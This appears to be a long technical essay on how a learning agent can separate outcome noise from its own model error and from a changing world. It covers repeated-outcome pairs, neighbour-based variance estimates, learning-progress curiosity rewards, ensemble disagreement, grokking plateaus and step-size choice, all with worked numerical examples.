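The same trade-off appears in how fast a model learns. Barber lists standard rates for different assumptions. If the true probabilities follow a formula with a fixed number of unknown parameters, halving the average error takes four times as much data. Suppose instead that ten numbers describe each situation, and the agent assumes only that probabilities don't change too abruptly between similar situations. Halving the error with a standard nearest-neighbour method then takes about 4,000 times as much data. If the probabilities also vary smoothly, it takes about 130 times as much.

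Earlier work that Barber cites shows that the agent cannot learn from the data how smooth the world is and shorten its interval at a given point accordingly. A method that remains valid in rough worlds cannot give shorter intervals in a smooth one. The agent therefore has to decide in advance how much roughness to allow for.

The sceptics have a good point, since the data may never show that the assumption was wrong. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where some standard assumptions cannot be verified from naturally generated data. These assumptions can hold or fail in the same problem depending on where the designer draws the line between agent and environment.

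The agent can use its own data to refute some assumptions. If it assumes that all cells are equally slippery, it can compare the blue cells with the red ones, or those near the wall with those in the middle. A success rate of 70% in one group and 30% in the other would show that the assumption is false. Equal rates would not prove it, because the cells might still differ in a way that follows no visible pattern. The designer then has to rely on other knowledge, such as that floors of the same material are usually about equally slippery. That could be wrong in a particular building, but it is a much better guide than treating every conceivable floor as equally likely.

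## Can noise be told apart from ignorance?

An agent that knew the noise floor could subtract it from its average loss to get its model error. Barber's theorem shows that an agent can't find the floor from one outcome per situation without further assumptions. The agent therefore needs either a second outcome from the same situation or an assumption that lets it learn about one situation from others.

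### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that earns a reward equal to its prediction error will stay in front of a television that shows static, because the error there never falls. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* traces this noisy-TV problem to work by Burda and colleagues in 2018 and distinguishes two versions. In one, the static is part of the surroundings. In the other, the agent holds the remote control and one of its actions turns the static on, so it can produce noise anywhere and walking away from the screen doesn't help.

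*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured the failure in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a model can learn. Each cell in the right half shows 200 new random pixels at every visit. Error is the straight-line distance between the forecast and the pattern. The best forecast for a random pixel is 0.5, halfway between black and white, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07, per cell. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error started at the border between the halves, and by step 15,000 it was spending almost no time in the learnable half. After 35,000 steps, its model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable patterns, compared with 2.35 for the model of an agent that moved at random.

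A model that forecasts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07 in both halves, so at the start the halves look as alike to the agent as the fair coin and the lamp switch did.

### Two outcomes from the same situation

Suppose a machine hands the agent one coin after another. Half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, but they all look the same. If the agent tosses each coin once, it sees heads half the time, just as it would with fair coins. If it tosses each coin twice, it sees two heads with probability

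0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

whereas fair coins give two heads only 25% of the time. The excess is 0.16. A model that forecasts 50% for every coin is off by 0.4 each time, and 0.4² is also 0.16.

If p is a coin's chance of heads, the chance of two heads is the average of p² over all the coins the model can't tell apart. The chance expected from fair coins is the square of the average p. The difference is the variance of p, which is the mean squared error of a model that forecasts the average p for every coin.

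| | Fair coins | Coins at 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads on both tosses | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Squared error of a 50% forecast | 0 | 0.16 |

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method:

1. Collect two independent outcomes for each situation.
2. Train a network to predict one outcome from the situation alone, and the other from the situation and the first outcome.
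3. Later, in a new situation, take any possible outcome y and read off its probability.
4. Enter y as if it had already happened once, and read off its probability again.

They call the last step cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's answer. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking. Similarly, if the network has the true probabilities, seeing another outcome should not change its forecast. The estimate is

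squared model error = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the coins this gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. The agent needs real pairs only for training, because in step 4 the network's guess replaces the first outcome.

The main theorem requires the network to be well calibrated on pairs. For example, among all the coins for which it forecasts two heads with probability 41%, 41% must land heads twice. The estimate is then correct on average over the situations in which the network gives the same forecasts. It also gives error bars through Chebyshev's inequality. If the estimated squared error is 0.0005, the forecast is within 0.1 of the true probability for at least 95% of the coins given the same forecasts.

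Using pairs of outcomes also avoids the problem that Bengs and colleagues found with training a learner to report its ignorance. No loss on single outcomes can distinguish a learner that is certain a coin is fair from one that is certain the coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks these equally likely. An ordinary proper loss on pairs can distinguish them, because the first learner gives two heads in a row a probability of 25% and the second gives it 50%.

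The agent does not need to assume calibration if it has some held-out pairs of outcomes from the same situation. It subtracts any forecast q from each outcome in a pair (1 for success, 0 for failure) and multiplies the two differences. Because the outcomes are independent, the average product in a situation with true success probability p is (p − q)², the squared model error with no contribution from noise.

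The two worlds described earlier, one with a fair coin flip in every situation and one with fixed outcomes, look the same from single outcomes. The model forecasts 50% in every situation. If the outcomes are fixed, the two errors in each pair are equal, so their product is always 0.25. If the outcomes are fair flips, the product is 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability and averages zero. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that average is 0.008, so the agent is very unlikely to confuse the two worlds.

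For problems with only two possible outcomes, Johnson and colleagues use these products to build intervals for the true probability that are valid for any model and any world. But the intervals are fairly wide. In an example with a million held-out pairs and the settings they chose, the 95% interval would extend about 0.09 on either side of the forecast, even for a model with accurate error estimates. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations, so it may fail in a particular one.

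### Tests with images, text and a frozen lake

To test such an estimate, researchers need to know the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, and treated the share of people who chose a label as its true probability. They trained their networks on two randomly chosen labels per picture. The other methods got the same two labels as separate examples, so all the methods had the same amount of data. In a harder version, the team added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table gives squared errors, summed over the classes.

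| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network with a Gaussian-process output | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled in the harder version, but its disagreement did not change, presumably because the eight networks failed in the same way on the scrambled pictures. The estimates from pairs followed the error as the networks got worse, which is the clearest evidence in favour of pairs.

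In another test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. It had not learned digit 2,506, but it gave some probability to the statement that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N. When the researchers entered that statement as an earlier answer, the model gave it more than ten times the probability, which marked the statement as a guess. The share of false statements stayed slightly below the limit the theory predicts. A few malformed statements produced confidence scores of 10,000 or more, though a calibrated model's scores can never exceed 1. The calibration assumption can therefore fail badly for some statements even when it holds for most of the data.

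The third test is closer to planning. A model learned to imitate experts who took shortcuts across a frozen lake and always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model's input showed the patch only half the time. Each training pair consisted of two routes from the same lake with the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected every route across the ice and kept those that went around, even though the training data contained no examples of anyone falling in.

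Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend the method to numerical outcomes, such as forces or distances. Their network predicts a number, takes it as an additional input and predicts again. The covariance of the two predictions measures the error. They prove that, for a calibrated network, this covariance equals the variance of the true average outcome across situations that the network can't tell apart.

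The covariance therefore reveals only errors in the average. Suppose a robot always slides one metre in one cell, but in another it slides zero or two metres with equal probability. A model that confuses the cells still predicts the right average in both, so the covariance is zero and a planner that has to avoid two-metre slides would get no warning of the error.

Foglia and colleagues tested the method on the forces on a wing in a wind tunnel. The average covariance was about 12 times higher at an air speed below any in the training data, although it varied a lot between runs. In a test on drone noise, the covariance rose by 139% when they left all two-bladed propellers out of the training data, and by 49% when they left out the three-bladed ones, which lie between types the network had seen. The predictions were also worse for the two-bladed propellers, so the covariance ranked the two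 cases correctly. They did not check whether the size of the covariance matched the size of the prediction errors.

### When an agent can get a second outcome

In the grid world, the agent gets another outcome whenever it returns to a cell, with no extra effort. In a simulator, it can save the state, take an action, restore the state and take the action again with new random numbers. For labelled pictures, the designer can ask another person to label the same picture. Repetition is harder for a physical robot because it can't put its joints, the lighting and every object back exactly as they were, and some actions, such as dropping a vase, can't be repeated.

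The two outcomes must also be independent. Foglia and colleagues prove that using one outcome twice makes the network output the total variance, noise included. In the coin example, a copied toss gives two heads half the time, so even a fair coin appears to have a squared model error of 0.25.

Partial dependence causes a smaller error of the same kind. For the wing, the team drew both sets of outcomes from the same ten-second recording, and for the drones, it cut each recording in two. Anything that stays constant during a recording but varies between recordings, such as a slightly misplaced sensor, affects both outcomes and looks like ignorance.

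An agent in the world therefore has to decide how long to wait between attempts. In the cell that is wet half the time, a 50% forecast is exactly right if the state doesn't include wetness. But if the agent tries "right" twice within a minute, the floor is in the same condition both times. As with the 90% and 10% coins, the agent succeeds twice with probability 0.41 and estimates a squared error of 0.16. If it makes the second attempt on another day, when the floor's condition is independent of the first visit, it succeeds twice with probability 0.25 and estimates zero.

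Both answers are useful. The quick pair shows that something the agent cannot observe affects the outcome, and that a better sensor might help. The pairs from the frozen lake do the same, since both routes share a patch that may be hidden from the model. The slow pair measures model error as defined here, relative to what the agent observes. A designer has to decide which kind of pair the agent should collect, because the outcomes alone don't show how long the hidden condition lasts.

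Pairs also cover only the situations in which the agent collected them. When a planner finds a new route, it leaves those situations, and neither the calibration nor the held-out guarantee applies. Pairs are the best way to separate noise from ignorance where an agent can repeat itself, but they provide little protection on its first visit to a new place.

### Noise estimates from neighbouring situations

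If exact repeats are unavailable, the agent can use near repeats. Suppose it records how far a robot slides when it brakes at many points on a floor. At two nearby points the true average slides are 1.0 and 1.2 metres, and the random variation has a variance of 0.25 at both. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one slide from each point, then

average of (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2 = noise variance + (gap between the true averages)²/2

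which is 0.25 + 0.02, or 0.27. For points whose averages are 1.0 and 3.0 it would be 2.25. Close neighbours therefore nearly reveal the noise, and the agent never has to learn the averages themselves.

*Optimal-k difference sequence in nonparametric regression* (2022) gives the simplest version, which the statistician John Rice proposed in 1984. Rice's method orders the points along a line and averages half the squared difference between consecutive outcomes. Tong, Ma and Wang (2013), in *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function*, also use pairs that are further apart. They fit a line to the squared differences against the squared distance between the points, and take its value at distance zero.

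The agent can learn the noise much faster than it can learn the model, so it could know how predictable its world is long before it can predict it accurately. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Nearly-minimax variance estimation under rough random design*, worked out how fast the best possible noise estimate improves with more data in the worst case. Suppose ten numbers describe each situation. If the agent assumes only that the true average outcome doesn't change too abruptly between similar situations, halving the error of the noise estimate takes about 11 times as much data. If the agent also assumes that its slope doesn't change abruptly, halving the error takes about five times as much. Halving the learned model's error takes about 4,000 times as much data in the first case and 130 times as much in the second.

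Those rates assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false in a maze with one television. *Optimal estimation of variance in nonparametric regression with random design* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) lets the variance change from place to place, but only gradually. When a single number describes each situation and the averages don't change too abruptly, halving the error takes four times as much data if the variance is constant and eight times as much if it changes gradually. At the edge of a television screen the variance changes abruptly, so an estimate that averages across the edge would be wrong on both sides.

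Close neighbours are also hard to find when many numbers describe a situation. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019), a survey, notes that estimates of this kind are meant for close neighbours and smooth functions, often with a single input. With 1,000 points spread evenly over ten inputs, a box must span half the range of every input to contain one point on average.

A bad choice of neighbours always makes the agent overestimate the noise and underestimate its model error, because any gap between the true averages adds to the noise estimate. Underestimating model error is the dangerous mistake for a cautious planner. The effect is largest where small differences matter most, for example when a ball either clips the edge of a table or just misses it. In the world of fixed outcomes, where neighbouring situations are unrelated, the average half squared difference is 0.25, the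 same as for fair coin flips, so the agent would mistake all its ignorance for noise.

### Measuring noise before learning the model

A stronger assumption than smoothness is that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. With d inputs, learning the weights takes a number of outcomes proportional to d. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) shows that estimating the noise level takes a number proportional to √d. For 10,000 inputs, that is some multiple of 100 outcomes instead of some multiple of 10,000. The paper generalises earlier work that required the inputs to follow a bell curve.

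Their simplest method assumes that the inputs average zero, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. Write x₁·x₂ for the sum of the products of two points' inputs, which is large when the inputs are alike. For two different points,

average of y₁ × y₂ × (x₁·x₂) = variance that the weights explain

If the inputs influence the outcome, points with similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes and the left side is positive, whereas if the outcome is pure noise, the left side averages zero. A single pair provides very weak evidence, but 1,000 outcomes form 499,500 pairs. Subtracting the explained variance from the total variance of the outcomes leaves the noise. The agent has to estimate only one number, the total strength of the weights, and the errors in the 10,000 separate weights largely cancel in that total.

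An agent in front of a television could use this to find out whether there is anything to learn before it has learned it. Kong and Valiant suggest a similar use in medicine, where researchers could collect small samples of genetic data and of another kind of data, then estimate which would improve predictions more if collected in bulk.

The method depends heavily on its assumptions. If the inputs are correlated in an unknown way, the data required grows almost as fast as d. Kong and Valiant prove that without any limit on how strong the weights are or how unevenly the inputs vary, no method can tell a noise-free rule from pure noise with much less data than learning the rule would take. This is because the rule may depend on combinations of inputs that hardly vary in the data. If the true rule is nonlinear, the method counts whatever a weighted sum misses as noise. The method also requires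 independent examples, but an agent's successive states depend on each other.

### A second network that predicts the error

Agents that learn from camera images usually satisfy none of these conditions. Some of them train a second network to predict how wrong the first one will be, and use its output as a baseline. In Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes, the reward is

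reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual observation. The agent updates its model at intervals and keeps a log of recent errors. The second network learns from this log what error the model had before the latest update. The reward is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the model's error falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. On static, the old and new models are equally wrong on average, so the average reward is about zero.

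The paper tested this on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. Coverage is the share of regions the agent visited, out of 100 that each span a range of positions and speeds.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
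| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

In principle, an ensemble should also stop rewarding exploration of noise, since all its models eventually predict the same average. But this takes time, and until then their predictions for the noisy action differ. Under noise, Learning Progress Monitoring led the ensemble by six points, but this could be chance, since each method had only five runs and its own results had a spread of 14.6 points. It is more convincing that noise reduced its coverage by 9 points and the ensemble's by 30. Without noise, however, Learning Progress Monitoring explored less than the ensemble.

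The paper also offers a theoretical justification. It proves that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c and, under a mild condition, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is. Information gain here is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after it sees some data. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that a larger reward always reflects more learning. The theorem doesn't establish this, because two quantities can satisfy both conditions and still move in opposite directions.

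For example, suppose the agent considers three models equally likely. The first model fits one data set about 20 times better than either of the other two. The first two models fit another data set equally well, but the third fits it about 500 million times worse, which nearly rules it out.

| Relative fit of the three models | c × reward | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, e⁻³, e⁻³ | 2.00 | 0.73 |
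| 1, 1, e⁻²⁰ | 6.67 | 0.41 |

The reward more than triples while the information gain falls by almost half. The reward is large in the second case because it averages the logarithms of the fits, and one very poor fit dominates that average. But the agent learns less because it still can't choose between the two models that fit.

The theorem also describes a different quantity from the one the agent computes. The theorem's baseline is an average over every model the agent considers possible, weighted by the prior, and its reward can never be negative. The agent's baseline comes from the logged errors of a single network, and on static its reward is often negative by chance. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, so they are still evidence that the method helps exploration. But neither the experiments nor the theorem shows that the size of the reward measures how much there is to learn.

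Bhaskara and Wang instead compare the model's current error with the error they expect to remain at the end of training. Their second network, the critic, estimates this from the situation and the action:

reward = current error − critic's estimate of the final error

If the estimate is zero, this reward becomes Schmidhuber's reward for errors, and if the estimate is the model's error just after an update, it becomes a version of his reward for improvement. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so the critic also trains on the error just after each update. Unlike Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, the critic averages this error over many visits and applies what it learns in one cell to similar cells.

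In the grid of pixel patterns, the agent with the critic spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. An agent that moved at random spent 42.6% there, and one that received the true noise floor spent 95.3%. The models' final errors on the learnable patterns were 1.86 with the critic, 2.35 with random movement and 1.74 with the true floor. Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain these errors, because an agent with a simpler critic, which kept a separate average for each cell, spent only 32.0% of its late steps there and still ended with an error of 1.91.

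Bhaskara and Wang report that the critic came within 5% of the true noise floor in the random half after 400 steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has learned only to forecast 0.5 already has an error equal to the floor there. The learnable half is a better test, since its true floor is zero. There the critic's estimate rose during the first 500 steps, following the model's large errors, and fell only as the model learned the patterns.

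The critic therefore tracks the model's present error, which equals the noise floor only where the model has nothing left to learn. In the learnable half, the reward was positive because the error tended to be larger before each update than after it. If the error there had stopped falling before the model learned the patterns, for example because the network was too small, the critic would have counted the remaining error as noise. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage for exploration, because the agent doesn't waste time on patterns its model can't learn, but a planner that subtracted the critic's estimate would treat the model as accurate on those patterns.

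## Does a model that has stopped changing have to be accurate?

When an agent's predictions stop improving in some part of the world, it may have learned everything it can there, or it may be stuck. Its learning progress is zero either way. In a stationary grid world with a separate tally for each action, the tallies approach the true probabilities as visits accumulate, so the agent can't get stuck. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, but researchers often take zero progress to mean mastery. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), on training agents to play Minecraft, says that progress returns to zero after convergence because the agent "has learned everything there is to learn on this task".

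### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true rule is y = x², with no noise, and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent's model class contains only straight lines. Because the curve is symmetrical, the best line is flat, and its height is the average of x², which is 1/3. Its mean squared error is

average of x⁴ − (average of x²)² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089

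The noise floor is zero, so all of this is model error. A line fitted to n points differs slightly from the best line, which adds about 0.23/n to the error. If the agent trains an ensemble of lines on random resamples of its data, their disagreement is also about 0.23/n.

| Points | Mean squared error | Ensemble disagreement | Fall in error over the last tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0912 | 0.0023 | 0.00025 |
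| 1,000 | 0.0891 | 0.00023 | 0.000025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0889 | 0.000023 | 0.0000025 |

Disagreement and learning progress go to zero, but the error stays at 0.089. If the agent also learned a noise level, it would settle on a variance of 0.089, even though the rule has no noise. The critic that Bhaskara and Wang trained to estimate the noise floor would make the same mistake.

The agent can discover the problem by plotting its errors against x. Where x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the outcomes average 0.25 below the line, and elsewhere they average 0.25 above it. If the errors were noise, both averages would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.013 for 1,000 points. Fitting a second straight line to the errors would not help, because the first fit has already removed any linear trend. The agent has to look for patterns that its model class can't represent.

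The agent can also compare neighbouring points. With 100 points scattered at random, half the squared difference between neighbours averages about 0.0005. Noise can therefore explain less than 1% of the error, and the rest must come from the model.

These checks are easy with one input. With a thousand inputs, the agent doesn't know which of them to plot its errors against, and close neighbours are hard to find. Revisits would still work, since the same x always gives the same y.

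### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes the same failure in ensembles of linear models, where the models' misfit is counted as noise. It argues that the problem disappears when the models are expressive enough, and large neural networks can approximate almost any rule.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that even expressive models can be biased. Networks trained on limited data need regularisation, which prevents overfitting by favouring simple rules, but this can keep a network from learning the true function even when the network could represent it. They tested an ensemble on a curve that swings up and down more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4, with very little noise, and is smooth but noisy further right. On the left, the networks missed the true curve in the same way, so they disagreed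 little, and they greatly overestimated the noise. The ensemble in Johnson and colleagues' harder picture test failed in a similar way.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the error an ensemble can reveal. They use the log-loss version of the identity for squared error:

average model error of the members = disagreement + model error of the pooled prediction

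The pooled prediction averages the members' log probabilities and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to one. The last term is error that the members' disagreement does not reveal. In a family of small models that predict text one character at a time, making the models ten times larger would reduce the disagreement by about 17% and the hidden error by about 32%, according to the fitted curves. Disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of the total error as the models grow. Five families of public models showed the same trend.

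This is encouraging, but the invisible part depends on the noise floor of text, which the team could only estimate. In the character models, disagreement also changed little with more data after an early phase, so it doesn't always vanish as it does with straight lines. Training the members to disagree more increased disagreement mainly by making the individual members worse, so it did not solve the problem.

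Sometimes a model that has stopped changing is inaccurate because it lacks data, not because its model class is poor. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example that translates easily to the grid world. All the agent's experience comes from one cell, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In a second cell, which the agent never enters, "right" either always works or never works, with equal odds, and experience in the first cell gives no evidence about which. However many times the agent visits the first cell, its best forecast is a 50% chance that "right" works in the second. Its model error in the second cell is 0.693 nats, which a single visit there would remove.

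Young proves that the members of an ensemble can all converge on this 50% forecast, so their disagreement falls to zero. The proof covers models trained across many possible worlds to predict from whatever data they receive. For networks that fit one fixed data set exactly, Young finds that disagreement instead reflects the scale of the random starting weights, which the designer chooses. In both cases, disagreement fails to measure what the agent doesn't know about the second cell.

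### Slow learning and the progress window

A model may also be improving too slowly for the agent to notice. The agent measures progress by comparing its current model with an older one, and it has to choose how old. If the loss falls by 0.0001 with each update, it falls by 0.2 over 2,000 updates, but chance variations can easily hide the change from a single update. An agent that compares its model with a recent one may therefore give up on transitions that are hard but learnable, while an agent that uses a much older model may stay too long where learning has already finished.

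Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, note that a long window is also expensive if the agent has to store every model in between. They found more than three stored copies impractical. Their remedy is to keep a single old model and move its weights slightly towards the current ones after each update:

old model ← γ × old model + (1 − γ) × current model

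Here γ is the decay rate of the average, set to 0.9995, not the discount factor. The old model is a weighted average of past models with an average age of about 2,000 updates, or 8,000 environment steps. The reward is the old model's loss minus the current model's loss on the same data.

Kim and colleagues tested this in two simulated rooms, where the agent stood in the middle and could only turn to look around. In the mixed room, the first quarter contained a motionless ball, the second a ball moving back and forth, and the third a ball moving at random. The fourth contained a more complex behaviour, such as one ball chasing another or a ball hiding when the agent looked at it. In the noisy room, three quarters contained random motion. The team tested both rooms with eight versions of the complex behaviour.

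The table gives the final loss of an agent that looked around at random, divided by the final loss with each reward, so higher is better. The last column counts the behaviours for which the agent fixated on random motion.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over the slowly updated model | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over the model one update ago | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
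| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

With the one-update window, the agent had no clear preference for the complex behaviour in seven of the eight cases. Kim and colleagues explain that the two models were often too similar to produce a useful signal.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the performance plots use only the best five of ten runs, and the average of 13.79 has a standard error of 5.29. The team also tested a fixed window of only one update, although they could have stored up to three models. The results show that a one-update window is too short, but not that a slow average beats a fixed window of the same length.

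### Plateaus and delayed generalisation

A window doesn't help if the loss stays flat for longer than the window lasts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming puzzles it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They first gave it partial credit, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Without the partial credit, training stayed stuck. A low, flat success rate could therefore be followed by either success or continued failure.

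*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such plateaus can occur when a model trains on tasks of mixed length. Until the model can reliably solve the longer tasks, most of its rewards on them come from lucky guesses, which teach it almost nothing. Both works study a policy's success at tasks, but predictive models can plateau too.

In the best-known example, from *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97. It was nearly perfect on those entries within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Researchers now call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

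The loss on the unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so an agent that tested its model on held-out data would have seen it getting worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi's proposal to ignore the sign of learning progress would have kept the agent exploring, but it could not have predicted the later improvement. On a more complicated formula, the network never generalised within the available training time, even when trained on 95% of the table.

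These delays occurred mainly when the network had barely enough data. On a related task, training on 1% less of the table increased the typical delay by 40 to 50%. An agent that left because it saw no progress could therefore miss the data that would have ended the plateau.

Power and colleagues trained on the same entries repeatedly, whereas an agent keeps receiving new experience. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that plateaus also occur with new data. Their small transformer received new sequences of 16 numbers at every step and had to add each number to the one before it, modulo 17. It soon learned the first answer, which only required copying the first number. The loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly.

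During the plateau, the network was gradually learning which numbers to use for each answer. Gopalani and Hu tracked this through its attention weights, which determine how much each input influences an answer. Multiplying the weights on the correct inputs by ten made the network learn faster, which suggests that this progress led to the later improvement. An ordinary agent could not measure this progress because it would need to know which inputs were correct.

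Other signs of the plateau can be detected without knowing the correct answer. The network often repeated the same output, and its internal representations of different positions became almost identical. Gopalani and Hu also found these signs early in the training of larger language models. Such signs could warn an agent that its model is stuck, though the agent would need to know that the repetition wasn't a real feature of what it was modeling.

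The evidence for long delays in large models is weaker. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved versions of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They report that benchmark scores rose well after the loss on related training text had settled. But they grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which by itself makes each group's curve rise. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the scores were measured after further training on instructions, so the original training may not explain the delay.

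Muckatira and colleagues looked for a delay without this extra training. They tested models with 35 to 130 million parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs containing phrases from the training text than on pairs with new phrases. A sixth type showed no delay. This is better evidence that generalisation can lag behind familiarity, but the models were small and trained for only 2,000 steps.

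### Choosing what to explore and whether to trust a plan

Defenders of learning progress can accept all these examples. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, recommends avoiding goals that are too easy, impossible or currently too hard. On this view, the agent should ignore an error it can't reduce at present, whatever the cause.

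This is a good argument when the agent is choosing where to collect data. After 1,000 points, a second thousand would reduce the straight line's error by only about 0.0001, so the agent should collect data elsewhere. But if it can change its model class, it should do that first. Adding an x² term would let it fit the curve exactly from three different points.

The argument is weaker for plateaus, because the agent may still be able to learn. It should occasionally return to places where progress has stopped, especially if it has since gained new skills or a larger model. Agents that practise tasks have an advantage because their success rate has a known maximum of 100%. In the Minecraft paper, tasks with a low success rate get extra practice, but only if they also show progress. An agent learning a predictive model doesn't know the lowest loss it could reach, so it can't tell a poor model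 from a noisy world in this way.

To decide whether to trust a plan, though, the agent needs to know how large the error is, even if it can't reduce it. The ensemble Singh tested ranked errors well, which made it good for exploring, but its spread was far too small for judging a plan. Letting each member continue from its own predictions instead of the ensemble's average raised the share of errors within the spread at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%, still about half of what a correct error bar would cover.

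Treating misfit as noise can be worse than using an error bar that is too small. Suppose x in the straight-line example is how sharply a robot turns, from hard left at −1 to hard right at 1, and y is how many metres it slides. The robot falls off a ledge if it slides more than half a metre. The model predicts a slide of 0.33 metres for every turn, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the agent assumes a bell curve, it estimates a 29% chance of falling whichever turn it chooses.

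This estimate is correct on average over all turns, because x² exceeds 0.5 for 29% of the values of x. But the robot never falls when it goes straight and always falls when it turns as sharply as possible. If sharper turns save time, the planner will choose the sharpest one, since the estimated risk is the same for every turn. The agent would then fall every time, even though its overall risk estimate was perfectly calibrated on its past experience.

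The mistake grows over a longer plan. On flat ground, ten of the sharpest turns would produce slides totalling 10 metres. If the agent treats the errors as independent noise, it expects them to partly cancel out and predicts a total of 3.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.94 metres. The true total is about seven standard deviations above that prediction.

A cautious planner should therefore count all remaining prediction error as model error unless revisits or close neighbours show that some of it is noise. This is too pessimistic where outcomes are truly random, but it prevents the agent from dismissing a permanent misfit as noise. The agent also has to measure the error for the actions it plans to take. At the sharpest turn, the squared error is 0.44, about five times the average of 0.089, and the agent can discover this only by trying turns that sharp.

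## Can noise be told apart from a changing world?

Some models' estimates never settle. This may be because outcomes are random and each new batch of data pushes the estimates up or down, or because the true probabilities are changing and the estimates are tracking them. The agent needs to relearn only in the second case. If it relearns in response to noise, it discards good data, and if it mistakes a real change for noise, it keeps planning with outdated probabilities.

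Suppose "right" has worked 80% of the time in the slippery cell, and the agent now fails four times in a row. By chance alone, the first such run takes about 780 attempts on average. If someone has polished the floor and "right" now works only 20% of the time, four failures in a row are 256 times as likely as before. Whether a change is the better explanation also depends on how often floors change, which the agent can't tell from these four failures. If a floor changes once in 100,000 attempts, bad luck is about 390 times as likely as a change just before the run. If it changes once in 100 attempts, such a change is about 2.6 times as likely as bad luck.

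### Step sizes that adjust themselves

In changing environments, many agents replace the tally with a running estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (outcome − old estimate)

A tally is the special case in which the step size shrinks as 1/n, so old and new outcomes count equally. A fixed step size gives recent outcomes more weight, so the estimate can follow a moving target, but it also never stops fluctuating with the noise. The table gives the root-mean-square error of an agent that observes either a noisy target or a drifting target at every step. The noisy target has a fixed average and a noise variance of 1, while the drifting target has no noise but takes a random step with a variance of 0.1 each time.

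| Step size | Error on the noisy target | Error on the drifting target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

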